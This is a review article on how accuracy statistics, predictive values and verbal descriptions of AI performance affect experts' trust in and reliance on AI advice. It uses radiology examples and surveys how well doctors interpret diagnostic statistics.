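# Descriptive summaries and accuracy statistics: how AI performance information affects experts' trust calibration

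## Trust calibration and the kinds of performance information

Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and how well the system actually performs. The idea comes from research on autopilots and factory controllers, and researchers now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI) systems that advise experts. For instance, a radiologist may read a chest X-ray as normal while the hospital's AI system flags a collapsed lung. She must decide which reading goes into the patient's record, usually without a quick way to find out which is right. She can draw on what she has been told about the system: a figure for its accuracy, a description of where it does well and where it fails, or a rule about when to look again.

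Clinicians in this position often keep to their own view. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies of clinicians working with AI. It also describes hospital deployments in which clinicians rejected recommendations that conflicted with their first judgement, so patient outcomes did not change. Whether such rejections are sensible depends on how well the system performs with those patients and how well the clinicians perform without it.

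### Trust, reliance and the two errors

Trust is an attitude, the extent to which a person expects a system's output to be right and useful, while reliance is whether they follow that output or overrule it. In *Trust in automation* (2004), a review that much of the later work builds on, Lee and See described a chain in which beliefs about a machine shape trust in it, trust shapes an intention, and the intention leads to an action if circumstances allow. Trust therefore influences reliance but does not fully determine it. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still leave it off because switching it on takes too long. Someone may also rely on a system they have little faith in because they have no practical alternative.

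People can rely on automation too much or too little, and Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let it drift off course for 24 hours after an automated navigation system malfunctioned. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. When a system gives advice, over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both errors.

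Calibration concerns the attitude behind these actions. Trust is poorly calibrated when it exceeds what the system can do or falls short of it. Lee and See add functional specificity, the degree to which a person's trust follows the separate parts of a system instead of the whole. Suppose the X-ray system is very good with patients who can stand for the picture and poor with those who have to lie down. A radiologist who trusts it moderately on every film may be about right on average and still trust it too little with the first group and too much with the second.

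### How researchers measure trust and reliance

The simplest method of measuring trust is a rating scale. Participants in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) rated six statements, including "I trust the AI" and "I can depend on the AI", on a seven-point scale. Scales differ in which aspect of the AI they cover. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) used separate scales for trust in the AI's predictions, in the confidence score attached to each prediction, and in the AI's overall capability.

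It is not always clear what such scales measure. Scharowski, Brühlmann and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested the trust questionnaire that AI researchers use most, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. They showed 1,485 people interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. The answers fitted two scales, one for trust and one for distrust, better than the single scale from distrust to trust that the questionnaire's design assumes. This is consistent with an older argument in psychology that a person can trust and distrust the same partner at once, using the help while watching for mistakes. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) take up that argument in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*. An average over all the questions would hide whether someone both trusts and distrusts the AI.

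A trust rating alone cannot measure calibration, so researchers have to compare the rating with the system's performance. In *CRiDiT* (2026), a design for a test platform, the difference is Δ = H − M, where H is an estimate of the human's trust and M an estimate of the machine's trustworthiness. A gap above a chosen threshold counts as over-trust, an equally large gap in the other direction as under-trust, and anything in between as good calibration. The subtraction only makes sense if both estimates use the same scale, and it is not obvious whether a trust rating of five out of seven corresponds to an accuracy of 70 or 90 per cent. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* ("XAI" is short for explainable AI), Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) also asked participants to estimate the quality of each prediction, which is easier to compare with its actual quality.

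A higher trust rating therefore does not necessarily mean better calibration. A rise from four points to six improves calibration if the system is excellent and worsens it if the system is mediocre. Jackson and colleagues warn that clinicians at every level of experience may fail to recognise wrong advice, so raising their trust indiscriminately can make them defer to it more often and perform worse. A study that reports only that information "increased trust" does not show whether the information helped.

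In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' self-rated willingness to rely on an AI also correlated only moderately with how often they followed its advice (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18 per cent of the variation in how often they did so.

Many researchers therefore observe what people do. They may measure agreement, the share of decisions in which the person's final answer matches the AI's. But the person and the AI can reach the same answer independently, in which case the advice had no effect. To measure the effect of the advice, researchers ask people to answer first, then show them the AI's answer and let them revise their own. Switching is the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found this two-step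 procedure in 20. They object to agreement and switching as measures of appropriate reliance because neither accounts for whether the advice was right.

To illustrate the objection, suppose three readers each check 100 X-rays for a collapsed lung, with advice from a system that is right on 80 of them.

| Reader | Follows the system when it is right (80 cases) | Follows the system when it is wrong (20 cases) | Follows the system overall | Correct final answers |
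|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80 |
| B | 72 | 8 | 80 | 84 |
| C | 64 | 16 | 80 | 68 |

Only reader B can tell good advice from bad. Reader C follows right and wrong advice at the same rate and would have done better by copying every answer, as reader A does. But B and C follow the system equally often, and both might give it the same trust rating. Because their rate of following the system equals its accuracy, both appear perfectly calibrated.

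The more informative studies report agreement with the AI separately for correct and incorrect advice. A combined score can mislead, because if a system is right more often than wrong, people can raise their share of appropriate decisions just by following it more. Something like this seems to have happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026). Plain-language explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7 per cent) as without (40.0 per cent).

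Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, leave out the cases in which the person and the system started with the same answer. They use two rates. Relative AI reliance is how often the person took the AI's answer when their own initial answer was wrong and the AI's was right. Relative self-reliance is how often the person kept their initial answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong. Raees and Papangelis found the first rate in ten of their 22 studies and the second in nine.

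All these scores depend on whether the AI's advice turned out to be right. A novice who follows a system that is right 95 times in 100 acts sensibly even when the system errs, but the usual definition counts following the wrong advice as over-reliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point out that the definition can also produce contradictory diagnoses. When people with AI advice do worse than the AI alone, this suggests that they followed it too little, yet researchers who apply the usual definition to such experiments have attributed most of the loss to people accepting wrong advice.

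As a remedy, Guo and colleagues propose defining reliance as the probability that a person takes the AI's answer when the two disagree, and comparing it with the choices of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. The person's shortfall from this ideal can then be split into losses from following the AI too often or too rarely and losses from following it on the wrong cases. Reader C's losses are mainly of the second kind. The method needs a record of what people would have decided alone, which many experiments do not collect.

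Team accuracy is the share of final decisions that are correct, and it is the measure closest to what a patient cares about. Researchers call it complementarity when team accuracy exceeds both the person's accuracy alone and the system's alone. Reader B achieves this if her unaided accuracy is below 84 per cent. But team accuracy can also rise because people copy a system that is much better than they are. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, find this pattern in a group of studies in which AI advice with explanations improved people's decisions. The explanations did not raise people's performance above that of the AI alone in any of these studies.

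No single measure is enough, but few studies combine them. Only five of the 45 studies reviewed by Jackson and colleagues recorded attitudes, actions and performance together. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), researchers measure trust calibration and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, often by counting how many predictions users follow. A paper with "trust calibration" in its title may therefore not measure trust as an attitude.

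### Accuracy statistics

An accuracy statistic is a number that summarises a system's performance on a test set, a collection of cases whose right answers the developer already knows. Accuracy itself is the share of all cases that the system gets right. It can be misleadingly high when a condition is rare, because nearly all the patients are healthy and a program that never flags anyone would be right about all the healthy ones.

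For that reason, medical studies usually report sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, such as the share of patients with a collapsed lung whom it identifies. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it clears. The two can differ widely, and which matters more depends on whether a missed case or a false alarm does more harm.

Sensitivity and specificity start from the patient's true condition, which the radiologist does not know. She knows only whether the system flagged the film, and predictive values start from that result. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that have the condition, and the negative predictive value is the share of cleared cases that do not. Unlike sensitivity and specificity, predictive values depend directly on how common the condition is, so a figure from a specialist hospital may be badly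 wrong for a village clinic that uses the same software.

### Three differences between descriptive and numerical information

People who ask whether users need descriptions or statistics tend to picture a helpful paragraph and a bare percentage. Besides using words instead of numbers, the paragraph probably describes several types of case separately, whereas the percentage covers all cases at once. The paragraph may also recommend what to do, in addition to reporting facts.

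These differences are independent, so there are eight combinations. The examples below show how a developer might describe the invented X-ray system's sensitivity in each one.

| Form | Bare fact | Fact with usage advice |
|---|---|---|
| Overall, in numbers | The system finds 89 of every 100 collapsed lungs. | The system finds 89 of every 100 collapsed lungs. Check every film that it clears. |
| Overall, in words | The system finds most collapsed lungs but misses some. | The system finds most collapsed lungs but misses some. Check every film that it clears. |
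| By type of case, in numbers | The system finds 95 of every 100 collapsed lungs in standing patients and 65 of every 100 in patients lying down. | The system finds 95 of every 100 collapsed lungs in standing patients and 65 of every 100 in patients lying down. If the patient was lying down, check the films that it clears. |
| By type of case, in words | The system finds nearly all collapsed lungs in standing patients but misses many in patients lying down. | The system finds nearly all collapsed lungs in standing patients but misses many in patients lying down. If the patient was lying down, check the films that it clears. |

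A behaviour description is a statement of how the system performs on one recognisable type of case, with or without a number. A descriptive summary explains in words what the system does well and badly, and on which cases, as in the bottom row. Usage advice tells the user when to follow the system or look again. If this advice is given alone, the radiologist learns what to do with films of patients lying down, but not why.

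An experiment that compares the top left entry with the bottom right one changes all three things at once. If the second group does better, the words, the extra information about patients lying down, or the plain instruction to check may have helped. To learn whether words work better than numbers, an experimenter would have to compare two entries in the same column that cover the same cases.

The term "descriptive" adds to the confusion because some medical researchers use it as the opposite of "prescriptive". Jackson and colleagues report on an experiment in which descriptive advice conveys information neutrally and prescriptive advice tells the clinician what to do. A bare percentage would count as descriptive in this sense.

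Users usually get performance information during onboarding, the introduction and training that come before they work with a system. The accuracy they are told about then is the stated accuracy. Once they start work, they also form an impression of the system's accuracy from the cases they see. This observed accuracy may differ from the stated accuracy, if only because a few dozen cases are a small sample.

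### Explanations and confidence scores

Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information that can help people judge an automated system: performance (what it does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Most explanations of single outputs are process information. For example, a highlighted area on an X-ray shows which part of the image most influenced the system's answer. The radiologist must still judge whether that was a good reason for the answer, and the highlighting does not show how often the system has been right.

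A per-case confidence score is a number that a system attaches to one output, such as "82 per cent likely to be a collapsed lung". It changes from film to film, whereas a behaviour description stays the same for every patient of a given type. Participants in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) went along with the AI more when they saw a score above 80 per cent and less when they saw one below 60 per cent.

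Engineers also use "calibration" to describe a property of the model itself. A model's confidence is well calibrated if its scores match the true frequencies, so that it is right about 80 per cent of the time when it gives a score of 80. A user may still trust such a model far too much or too little.

In the skin cancer study by Ventura and colleagues, all 418 participants saw a score for the likelihood of melanoma with each picture of a skin lesion, a second score for how closely the picture resembled the system's training data, and a map of the areas that had influenced the result. The researchers varied the onboarding. Some people saw no examples, others saw confident or unconfident predictions, and one group also learned that slightly blurring or rotating a picture could greatly change the output. The information about blurring and rotation is a behaviour description, while the scores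 and the map concern one lesion at a time.

Published studies do not always separate these categories. Jackson and colleagues classify information about a model's overall performance under "global explanations", along with descriptions of its architecture, so an experiment on "explainable AI" may in fact have tested an accuracy figure.

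## What each kind of information allows a user to work out

Suppose a radiologist and an AI system disagree about a scan of type g, and she has no time for another test. If all errors are equally bad, she should follow the system if its accuracy on scans of that type, a(g), is higher than her own, h(g), and overrule it if it is lower.

To apply this rule, she needs to know the system's accuracy and her own for each type of case. An overall accuracy statistic gives only the system's average across all types.

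### When to overrule the system

In a hypothetical set of 100 scans, 80 are ordinary and 20 contain artefacts, such as blurring from a patient's movement. The system is right on 95 per cent of the ordinary scans and 40 per cent of the scans with artefacts. The radiologist is right on 80 per cent of each.

| Policy | Correct on ordinary scans (80) | Correct on scans with artefacts (20) | Total correct |
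|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the system | 76 | 8 | 84 |
| Never follow the system | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Follow it on ordinary scans only | 76 | 16 | 92 |

The system's overall accuracy is 84 per cent. If the radiologist knows only this figure and her own accuracy of 80 per cent, her best policy is to follow the system every time. If she also knows its accuracy on each type of scan, she can reach 92 per cent. A different system that was right on 84 per cent of each type would have the same overall accuracy, but she should never overrule it.

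A verbal description such as "less reliable on scans with artefacts" would lead her to the better policy here. But if the system were right on 85 per cent of the scans with artefacts instead of 40, the description would still be true, and the system would be more accurate than her on both types of scan. She would get 93 answers right by always following it and 92 by overruling it on scans with artefacts.

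She therefore needs to know how far the system's accuracy drops and whether it drops below her own. A reader who is right on 80 per cent of scans with artefacts can work this out from a description such as "wrong on most scans with artefacts". A vague description also does little harm when the two accuracies are close, because choosing the less accurate answer then makes little difference. In this example, if the description leads her to use her own answers, she gets one more scan wrong if the system is slightly better than she is and eight more right if it is much worse.

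With usage advice, she doesn't have to compare her accuracy with the system's. Following the advice "Read scans with artefacts yourself" gives her 92 per cent accuracy, but whoever writes it has to guess how good the readers are. A trainee who is right on only 30 per cent of scans with artefacts would do worse by following this advice. A specialist who is right on 97 per cent of all scans should overrule the system on ordinary scans too. All three readers can apply the rule if they know the system's accuracy on each type of scan and their own.

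In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023), users decided whether a blurred road image contained a traffic light. A "human-AI card" showed them the average accuracy of both the AI (78 per cent) and people (72 per cent). It also listed the AI's accuracy on six categories of image, including 90 per cent for images with more than five traffic lights, 62 per cent for one to four and 86 per cent for none.

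On these figures, an average person should overrule the AI on images with one to four traffic lights, unless people also do worse on those images. The card did not give human accuracy by category. A more basic problem is that a user trying to find out whether an image contains a traffic light cannot first sort the images by how many they contain. A behaviour description helps only if the user can recognise the type of case before she knows the answer. A radiologist, for example, can usually see that a scan is blurred, but she cannot tell that it shows no tumour until she has made the diagnosis.

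### From sensitivity to the meaning of a flag

Sensitivity and specificity have the same drawback, since they are the system's accuracy on patients with the condition and patients without it, respectively. Suppose both are 90 per cent and two clinics each test 1,000 patients. The condition affects 5 per cent of patients at one clinic and 30 per cent at the other.

| | 5 per cent prevalence | 30 per cent prevalence |
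|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 50 | 300 |
| Correct flags | 45 | 270 |
| False alarms | 95 | 70 |
| Positive predictive value | 45/140, about 32 per cent | 270/340, about 79 per cent |
| Negative predictive value | 855/860, about 99 per cent | 630/660, about 95 per cent |

The system is 90 per cent accurate overall at both clinics, but about two in three flags at the first are false alarms. A clinician looking at a flagged scan needs the positive predictive value because, as *Prevalence threshold (ϕe) and the geometry of screening curves* points out, she has to interpret the result before there is a diagnosis.

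Developers still have a reason to report sensitivity and specificity. In theory neither depends on prevalence, so buyers can use them to compare products tested at different hospitals. *The predictive receiver operating characteristic curve* treats them as measures for technology assessment and health policy, and predictive values as measures for clinical decisions. *How to Ease the Pain*, a guide to bringing diagnostic tests to market, adds that comparing two tests by their predictive values is valid only if the populations are similar.

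A developer could give predictive values for several prevalences, or leave clinicians to calculate their own from sensitivity and specificity. However, *Diagnostic tests performance indices* claims that most clinicians misinterpret these two measures.

The clinic's prevalence is an average. Interpreting one patient's result requires her pre-test probability, the chance that she has the condition before anyone sees the result. Her symptoms may put it far above or below the clinic's average. Sensitivity and specificity can also vary between patients. *Analysis of Predictive Values Based on Individual Risk Factors in Multi-Modality Trials* gives the example of body mass index, which may affect both the risk of a disease and the accuracy of a scanner. In that case, researchers have to estimate sensitivity and specificity separately for each body mass index group.

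A clinician may have good reason to act on flags even when their positive predictive value is 32 per cent. If she investigates all 140 flagged patients at the first clinic, she finds 45 cases and investigates 95 patients unnecessarily. That is worthwhile if missing a case is more than about 2.1 times as harmful as investigating a healthy patient. The rule of siding with the more accurate party holds only when both kinds of error are equally bad.

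Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, propose a general test under which people have enough information if a perfectly rational person could use it to work out the best decision. They imagine an experiment in which participants decide whether to book flights with help from a model that predicts delays. The participants know that the model is 80 per cent accurate and that each wrong decision costs them 50 cents. They also see a confidence score for each prediction, but they are not told exactly what it is the probability of, or how often flights are late. Even a perfectly rational person could not calculate the chance of a delay from this, so the researchers have no standard by which to call anyone's choices biased.

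Hullman and colleagues found 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that drew conclusions about flaws in human judgement. Only ten gave participants enough information in at least one condition. In the other 29, some of what looked like poor judgement may have been a reasonable guess about facts the researchers had left out.

### Combining two opinions

The radiologist can treat a flag as a second opinion that adds to her own suspicion, rather than choosing between her answer and the system's. How much it should add depends on whether the system used evidence she has already taken into account.

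Suppose her own readings also have 90 per cent sensitivity and specificity, and both she and the system judge a scan positive at the clinic with 5 per cent prevalence. If they make their errors independently, the system's flag raises the probability that the patient has the condition from 32 to 81 per cent. If they always make the same errors, because both react to the same shadow on the scan, the probability stays at 32 per cent.

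Economists use the term "correlation neglect" for treating overlapping evidence as independent. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models its effects mathematically. The paper defines the value of information as the most that information could reduce a decision-maker's expected loss. If H is what the user knows and A is the AI's signal, the AI's value to the user is v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H), the value of having both minus the value of H alone. This can be far smaller or far larger than v(A), the AI's value on its own.

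In their model, an AI whose evidence overlaps little with the user's always helps. With a moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the user's decisions worse, because the harm from double counting shared evidence exceeds the benefit of the new information. When the overlap is high, advice never leads to the best outcome, and either the human or the AI should decide alone. The model assumes that users ignore the overlap entirely, so it may overstate the harm for people who allow for some of it. Still, no accuracy statistic or behaviour description for the AI alone shows how much the AI would add to what a particular user knows. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) presents a method for estimating this from the decisions of both the user and the AI.

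Even well-calibrated confidence scores for each scan do not always make behaviour descriptions unnecessary. The radiologist could compare a score directly with her own confidence if it gave the true probability for that particular scan, but good calibration does not guarantee this. The system in the first example is right on 84 of the 100 scans, so it could give every scan a score of 84 per cent and be perfectly calibrated, yet the scores would not help her identify the scans on which it fails.

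People may also misjudge a score that is informative. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, showed lay people predictions about rain or loan repayments. Calibrating the model was not enough to bring participants' decisions closer to its predictions, but further adjusting the calibrated probabilities to offset how people perceive them was. Under the researchers' formula, people treat a stated 90 per cent as if it were about 79 per cent. Participants' trust ratings did not differ noticeably between the methods. The study measured how closely decisions tracked the predictions, which does not show how good the decisions were.

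### Separating two kinds of loss

The ideal decision-maker in the framework of Guo and colleagues sees the case and both answers, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and picks the more likely one. Her expected score is the rational benchmark. In the first example, the benchmark is 92 if the type of scan is the only clue to which answer is right. The rational baseline, here 84, is the higher of the scores from always following the system and never following it. Choosing case by case can therefore add at most eight correct answers.

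Guo and colleagues split a real user's shortfall into two parts by calculating the best score the ideal decision-maker could reach if she had to follow the system exactly as often as the user does. The gap between the benchmark and this score is the reliance loss, which comes from following the system too often or too rarely. The gap between this score and the user's actual score is the discrimination loss, which comes from failing to tell good advice from bad.

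For example, suppose each scan needs a yes or no answer, and the radiologist and the system disagree on 30 of the 100 scans. Of those 30, 18 are ordinary scans, and the system is right on 15 of them. The other 12 have artefacts, and the system is right on 2. These counts fit the accuracies given earlier.

| How the user handles the 30 disagreements | Best score at that rate | Expected score | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
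|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the system on the 18 ordinary scans | 92 | 92 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows it on all 30 | 84 | 84 | 8 | 0 |
| Follows it on 24, at random | 88 | 83.2 | 4 | 4.8 |
| Follows it on 18, at random | 92 | 82.4 | 0 | 9.6 |

A user who always follows the system relies on it too much. But a warning that doesn't identify the risky scans may lead her to follow the system at exactly the ideal rate and still do worse than before. Knowing the system's overall accuracy can help her decide how often to follow it. To reduce the discrimination loss, she needs information that distinguishes one scan from another.

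Guo and colleagues applied the method to data from earlier experiments. In one, by Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. Participants followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of their loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues conclude that explanations might do more good by helping people recognise where the AI is likely to fail than by adjusting their overall trust in it.

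Their calculation probably overstates the discrimination loss, since it assumes the ideal decision-maker knows how each recorded case turned out. They report reaching the same conclusions with a more cautious calculation.

The reanalysis also covers a study by Lai and Tan (2019), who asked people to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI that was consistently better at it than they were. Participants who saw the AI's accuracy had about the same reliance loss as participants who saw a heatmap explanation, but a smaller discrimination loss. It is unclear why a figure that was the same for every review would help people tell the reviews apart. Perhaps it showed them how sure they had to be before overruling the AI, so they overruled it only when they felt certain. The reanalysis does not test this.

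### Failures that fit into a short description

The pattern of a system's errors determines whether a developer can describe its failures briefly. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) call the division between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong the "error boundary". They studied how people learn this boundary through a game in which online workers checked objects on an assembly line with advice from an AI called Marvin. Workers could not judge the objects themselves. They earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. They could instead press a button that computed the answer but earned them nothing. Accepting advice therefore made money on average only where Marvin was right more than 80 per cent of the time.

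Workers scored higher when Marvin failed on one combination of features, such as red squares, than when it failed on two, such as red squares and small circles. Scores generally fell as the objects gained more features. Even a simple pattern of failure took time to learn. When Marvin failed on all small circles, one worker learned to distrust the small red ones, lost money on small blue ones, and only later realised that colour did not matter.

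Randomness made learning even harder. When Marvin failed on most objects of one kind and never on others, workers' choices improved over time. When it failed on 85 per cent of objects of one kind and 15 per cent of the rest, workers hardly improved and chose correctly only about half the time. The payoffs may partly explain this, because accepting advice on the safer objects earned an average of 1 cent in that version instead of 4, so workers gained little by learning which objects were safer. Each condition had only 25 workers, and the researchers discarded the lowest-scoring quarter, which may have hidden some failures to learn.

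These workers learned from feedback and received no descriptions, but the same properties limit what a developer can write. "Fails on small circles" fully describes the errors of one version of Marvin. If errors fall on many unrelated combinations of features, the description becomes a long list. If errors are random, or depend on something the user cannot see, no description she can apply will separate good advice from bad, and she can use only an error rate.

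Real systems usually fall between these extremes. Mozannar and colleagues wrote an algorithm that searches for groups of similar cases in which people would do better by changing how they use the AI. A language model then describes each group. Its first description of one group of road images mentioned highways at night but left out that the roads were nearly empty, and the wording improved only after the algorithm supplied counterexamples. In one evaluation, up to a fifth of the cases in a group could call for the opposite decision, so a plain-language rule may be useful but not reliable in every case.

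In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, participants had to describe such groups themselves. Only half described them accurately, and those participants performed significantly better than the rest. This is a reason to give users a finished description, as Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) did with some success in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*.

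A user who knows when a system fails can sometimes avoid those situations. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a combat game in which the AI failed under specific conditions, such as when an enemy stood in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood such a condition could lure the enemy elsewhere before switching the AI on. In a hospital, the equivalent might be repeating a blurred scan.

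Bansal and colleagues also advise developers to consider giving up a little accuracy in exchange for errors that people can predict. In the scan example, a system that was right on 88 per cent of both types of scan would be more accurate overall than the one that fails on artefacts. But the radiologist's best option would be to follow it every time, which would get 88 scans right, whereas she can get 92 right with the less accurate system.

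## Tests of how professionals understand accuracy figures and verbal descriptions

A radiologist who knows a system's sensitivity and specificity, and how common the condition is at her clinic, has enough information to calculate how likely a flagged patient is to have it. Researchers have tested whether health professionals can do this since the 1970s. Nearly all their questions concern laboratory tests and scans rather than AI, but developers publish the same figures for AI systems, and the arithmetic is the same. Other researchers have similarly tested how professionals understand words such as "likely" and "rare".

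### What a positive result means

In 1978 Casscells and two colleagues asked 60 doctors, trainees and students at Harvard Medical School to estimate the chance that someone who tests positive for a disease has it. They were told that the disease affects one person in 1,000 and that the test comes back positive for 5 per cent of people without it. The answer is about 2 per cent, because among 1,000 people the test flags about 50 healthy ones and at most one who is ill. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (2004), in *How to Improve the Diagnostic Inferences of Medical Experts*, report that 27 of the 60 said 95 per cent and only 11 said 2 per cent. The question did not include the test's sensitivity, but that cannot explain an answer of 95 per cent, since a less sensitive test would make the true figure even lower.

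In *Medicine's Uncomfortable Relationship With Math* (2014), Manrai, Bhatia and colleagues repeated the 1978 study. According to Sinai EM, a teaching blog for emergency doctors, the team asked 24 senior doctors, 26 trainees and a handful of students, and fewer than a quarter calculated the predictive value correctly. That is little better than the 18 per cent in the original study.

Many of the wrong answers look like sensitivity mistaken for positive predictive value. In 1982 David Eddy described asking doctors about a mammogram with a sensitivity of 79 per cent and a false positive rate of 9.6 per cent, in a group of women of whom 1 per cent had breast cancer. By his account, 95 out of 100 doctors put the chance of cancer after a positive mammogram at 70 to 80 per cent, when it is 7.7 per cent. Eddy suspected that they had confused the two measures. His survey was informal and he did not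 specify who the doctors were, but he found the same confusion in medical textbooks and journal articles. At the clinic with 5 per cent prevalence, a radiologist who made this mistake would think that 90 per cent of the flags were right, when only 32 per cent are.

In a German survey that Windeler and Köbberling published in 1986, only 13 of 50 doctors knew that a positive test result is more likely to be right where the disease is more common.

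*How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?* (Whiting, Davenport and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 24 studies of this kind. In the studies that offered a choice of definitions, 76 to 88 per cent of health professionals picked the right one for sensitivity and 80 to 88 per cent the right one for specificity. They found it much harder to produce a definition themselves. In one study, 13 of 50 general practitioners said they understood sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value, but in interviews only one could define any of them.

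Participants did even worse at calculation. The share who correctly combined the prevalence with the test's accuracy ranged from none to 61 per cent in the thirteen studies that reported it. Most participants overestimated the probability of disease after a positive result. In the one study with questions only about a negative result, 56 per cent thought it made the disease more likely. Whiting and colleagues had no accepted tool for grading the quality of such studies, and the studies differed too much for them to calculate an average.

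Medical experience does not reliably help with diagnostic reasoning. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, gave eight problems to 30 physicians and 56 psychology and medical students. The problems used percentages because information about medical tests usually comes in that form. Depending on the problem, between 57 and 93 per cent of the physicians were wrong, and overall they did not score significantly better than the students.

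Hefter and colleagues also asked participants to rate their certainty in each answer from 0 to 4. They counted the rating as positive if the answer was right and negative if it was wrong, so someone who was only guessing would score near zero. The physicians averaged −0.55, so their confidence in wrong answers outweighed their confidence in right ones. Trainees averaged −1.24 and more senior doctors −0.15, although these groups had only 11 and 19 members. Misplaced confidence is a problem in itself because doctors who don't realize they have misunderstood a figure have less reason to ask for help.

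### Why counts are easier than percentages

One remedy is to replace percentages with natural frequencies, which are counts of people from a single imagined group, such as "45 of the 140 patients with a flag have the condition". Hoffrage and Gigerenzer illustrate the difference with a screening test for bowel cancer. In percentages, 0.3 per cent of people have the cancer, and the test is positive for 50 per cent of them and for 3 per cent of everyone else. To find the chance that a person with a positive result has cancer, a doctor must calculate:

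(0.003 × 0.5) / (0.003 × 0.5 + 0.997 × 0.03) ≈ 0.048

In natural frequencies, 30 of every 10,000 people have the cancer. Fifteen of these test positive, as do 300 of the other 9,970 people. The calculation is now 15 / (15 + 300), which gives the same 4.8 per cent.

This is easier because the counts already reflect the prevalence. Only 15 people with cancer test positive, partly because so few people have the cancer. Sensitivity leaves the prevalence out, so the doctor has to bring it back in. Replacing "per cent" with "out of" is therefore not enough, because "The system finds 89 of every 100 collapsed lungs" is still a sensitivity.

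Hoffrage and Gigerenzer also suggest that human minds evolved to handle counts, since people have always learned from one case after another, whereas percentages are a recent invention. Other psychologists think counts help mainly by making it obvious that the patients who are ill and test positive are part of the group who test positive. Some of Hoffrage and Gigerenzer's results help separate the effect of simpler arithmetic from that of the format. In some versions of their problems, they did the multiplication in advance and gave only how many people had the disease and tested positive, and how many tested positive in total, either as shares or as numbers.

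| Participants and version of the problem | Correct with percentages | Correct with natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| University students, usual figures | 16% | 46% |
| University students, multiplication done in advance | 28% | 50% |
| Medical students, usual figures | 18% | 57% |
| Medical students, multiplication done in advance | 50% | 68% |

Doing the multiplication for the medical students in advance raised their share of correct answers from 18 to 50 per cent, even without counts. Much of the benefit of natural frequencies for this group therefore seems to come from the simpler arithmetic. The other university students gained only 12 percentage points from having the multiplication done for them but 30 from the counts, so natural frequencies probably also helped them in some other way.

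Natural frequencies also help practising doctors. In *Using natural frequencies to improve diagnostic inferences* (1998), Hoffrage and Gigerenzer tested 48 physicians in Munich and Düsseldorf, who estimated the predictive value correctly in 10 per cent of cases when given percentages and 46 per cent when given natural frequencies. One physician, a university clinic director with 32 years of experience, added the sensitivity of a mammogram to its false positive rate and concluded that a woman with a positive result had a 90 per cent chance of cancer. When he was given the bowel cancer problem in natural frequencies, he said "But that's so easy" and answered correctly.

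Doctors can also learn to convert percentages into counts themselves. According to *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, 21 per cent of 160 gynaecologists solved a mammogram problem correctly before training in this method and 87 per cent after it. They might not take the time to do the conversion in a busy clinic.

Some comparisons exaggerate the effect of stating a problem in counts. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* (Johnson and Tubau, 2015) contrasts the 18 per cent of correct answers in the Harvard study with 72 per cent in a later experiment that used counts. But the later version also stated that the test detects every case, which the original left out, and asked for the answer in the form "__ out of __". The two experiments also had different participants.

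Even with natural frequencies, about half of the doctors and medical students in these experiments got the answer wrong. Pictures may help more than natural frequencies do. Whiting and colleagues describe a trial in which 23 per cent of answers were correct with percentages alone and 48 per cent with natural frequencies alone. When a picture was added, the figures were 68 per cent with percentages and 73 per cent with natural frequencies.

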